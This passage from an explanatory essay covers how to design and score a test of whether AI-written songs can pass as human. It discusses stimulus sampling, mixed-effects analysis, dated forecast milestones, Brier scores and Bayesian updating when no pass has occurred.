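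"Convincing" and "indistinguishable" also require different tests. If listeners correctly identified the AI song only 35% of the time, they would be hearing a difference but usually mistaking the human song for the machine's, so the AI song would be convincing but not indistinguishable. The singer's pass mark therefore has only an upper limit, which takes fewer trials to test than a range with two limits.

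### Sampling songs as well as listeners

Having six hundred people judge the same two songs would give a precise answer about those songs but hardly any information about AI songs in general. The Eastman faculty's vote on two mazurkas had this problem.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) reports a test in which people rated two paintings by AI and two by a human artist on a five-point scale. In the first pair, the AI painting scored 3.9 and the human one 2.7. In the second, the human painting scored 3.4 and the AI one 3.0. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who used only the first pair would have reported that people prefer AI art, and using only the second would have led to the opposite conclusion. The overall averages for AI and human paintings were about the same, but with only two of each, that could easily be luck.

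Suppose some pairs of songs are easier than others, so that the share of listeners who get a pair right varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 600 listeners and only five pairs, the margin of error for AI songs in general is about 14 points. Recruiting a million listeners would barely reduce that margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from which five pairs the researchers chose. With 100 pairs and the original 600 listeners, it falls to about 5 points.

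The singer's test has 600 listeners and 100 pairs, so AI would pass if listeners were right less than about 56% of the time. If her reason is correct, how often listeners are right should also differ between songs about loss and other songs. With 50 pairs of each kind, the margin of error for that difference is about 10 points, so the test could easily miss a difference of 5 points.

The analysis also has to account for variation between songs. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) explains the usual method, a mixed-effects model. It estimates how much individual listeners and songs differ from the average, and separates this variation from the effect the researchers care about. The results can then apply to songs and listeners beyond those in the test, provided the researchers sampled both sensibly.

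Ignoring differences between songs can make weak evidence look very strong. In one of the simpler analyses by Figueiredo and colleagues, chance alone would produce the advantage for similar pairs about 5 times in 10,000, compared with one time in ten in their mixed-effects model. Brain-imaging research has had the same problem. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, more than 60 of 100 articles should have treated the pictures, words or other items they used as a sample but did not. Treating them as a sample often cut the size of the reported effects by half or more.

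Ratings are harder to analyse if listeners rate songs one at a time instead of in pairs, because the AI songs and the human songs are different songs, and one group may vary much more than the other. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* gives an example in which a model that assumed the same variation in both groups produced a figure for it that fell between the two and was wrong for both. This didn't change the conclusion there because the effect was large, but effects in listening tests are often small.

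### Dated milestones in place of "never"

No deadline can refute "never" or confirm it, so the singer could be right all her life and never get any credit for it.

Dated milestones solve this problem by replacing her claim with forecasts that can be checked on a set date. She gives AI a 2% chance of passing by the end of 2027, 5% by the end of 2030 and 8% by the end of 2035. These numbers can't go down over time, because a song that passes by 2027 has also passed by 2030. They also show how confident she is. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will never do it can't give any deadline more than 10%. If she had given 40% for 2035, she would have been claiming only that AI probably won't do it soon.

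It helps to have harder milestones too, so that one pass doesn't end the exercise. For example, the singer could give separate probabilities that by 2035:

- AI passes the same test with professional songwriters as the listeners
- AI passes with ten-song albums instead of single songs
- AI passes with human songs that have just won major songwriting awards.

If AI then passes the basic test and the singer says that real musicians would not have been fooled, anyone can check how likely she thought that was in 2026. A milestone is still a proxy. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* says that the letter of a question can diverge from its spirit, but that a proxy is fine if it provides enough information about what people want to know.

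People should make their forecasts before the test begins. For events that could happen at an unknown time, Metaculus advises question writers to specify that forecasting closes retroactively at a point before the event begins. Otherwise, someone who hears that a company is about to announce that its AI passed the test could raise their forecast from 2% to 95% the night before and appear to have foreseen the result.

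### Scoring the sceptic and the enthusiast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a software developer gives AI a 30% chance of passing by the end of 2027, while the singer gives it 2%. If AI passes, the singer's score is (1 − 0.02)², or about 0.96, and the developer's is 0.49. If it doesn't, the singer's is 0.0004 and the developer's is 0.09.

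One result can't show which of them is the better forecaster, so suppose they each give the same probabilities for many such events and that one event in ten happens:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if one in ten happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.096 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.130 |

The best forecast is 10%, which matches how often the events happen. The singer still beats the developer, even though she was badly wrong one time in ten and people would remember those failures. The developer lost a little on each of the nine events that didn't happen, and these losses add up. Even a sceptic who gave 0% every time would average 0.100 and beat the developer. The developer beats the singer only if more than 16% of the events happen, which is halfway between their two forecasts.

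The scoring rule matters for people who mean "never" literally. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, a single success after a forecast of 0% brings an infinite penalty, which no number of correct forecasts can offset. The singer's 2% would still score better on average than the developer's 30% if one event in ten happened.

A few results can easily rank forecasters in the wrong order. If each of ten independent events has a 10% chance of happening, there is about a 26% chance that two or more of them will, in which case the developer will have the better average despite being the worse forecaster. Luck matters even more when the events are related, such as ten tests of AI music that all depend on the same few companies.

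The sceptic and the enthusiast must also forecast the same events for their Brier scores to be comparable. Somebody could get an excellent average by giving 1% to a long list of events that nobody expects. A sceptic who scores better on easy questions may therefore know no more about songs than an enthusiast who scores worse on hard ones.

### What to believe when AI still hasn't passed

Each year without a pass is some evidence that the limit is real. To see how much, suppose a researcher starts out 50% sure that AI can never pass the song test. If there is no such limit, she thinks there was a 60% chance that AI would have passed by now. If the limit is real, AI certainly won't have passed. Out of 100 equally likely cases:

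- In 50 the limit is real and AI has not passed.
- In 20 there is no limit but AI has not passed yet (40% of 50).
- In 30 there is no limit and AI has passed (60% of 50).

If AI has not passed, 70 cases remain, and the limit is real in 50 of them, so her confidence in the limit should rise from 50% to about 71%.

That figure depends heavily on the 60%, which is a guess:

| Chance that AI would have passed by now if there is no limit | Confidence in the limit after no pass |
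|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 90% | 91% |

Someone who expected AI to pass almost immediately should therefore change their mind much more when it fails than someone who always thought it would take decades. A forecast from before the test makes it harder to choose the number afterwards, when an enthusiast can say that nobody expected a pass so soon and a sceptic can say that everybody did. The developer's 30% could have come from the same beliefs as the researcher's, since a 50% chance that there is no limit times a 60% chance of a pass in that case gives 30%. If so, the developer should also now be 71% sure of the limit. The singer might have got her 2% by being 95% sure of the limit and giving AI a 40% chance of passing if she was wrong. She should then move only to about 97%, because she was nearly certain to begin with.

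The chance that AI will pass next year can rise even as the chance that it will ever pass falls. Falk, Lipson and Konold examine this puzzle in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (1994), using examples such as waiting for a bus that may not come. Suppose the researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that no limit exists, and that if none exists, AI is certain to pass within ten years and equally likely to do so for the first time in any of them. Each year then starts with a 5% chance. After six years without a pass, the chance that AI will ever pass has fallen from 50% to 29%, but the chance that it will pass in the seventh year has risen from 5% to 7%, because the 29% is divided among only four years.

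A forecast for a fixed period can therefore rise and then fall. In this example, the chance of a pass within the next three years goes from 15% at the start to 23% after seven years without one, then drops to 17% a year later. Someone asked a similar question about a much bigger AI advance in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, and one reply pointed to the same hope function. In real life nobody can be sure that the tenth year is the last possible one, so the fall would be more gradual.

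The calculation also assumes that somebody ran the test. If there is an 80% chance that AI could pass by now, but only a 25% chance that anyone would have tried and reported the result, the chance of a recorded pass is 20%. If no pass is recorded, the researcher's confidence in the claimed limit then rises only from 50% to 56%. This is roughly the situation with unaided songs, because companies have little reason to pay for a strict test when people already listen to songs made with human help.

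If people do run the test, recording only "no pass" leaves out much of what they learned. Listeners might identify the AI song 75% of the time in 2027 and 62% in 2029. AI would fail both tests, but its improvement would be easier to explain if there were no limit. If the researcher thinks such an improvement is three times as likely without a limit as with one, her confidence in the limit should fall from 71% to about 45%, slightly below where she started.
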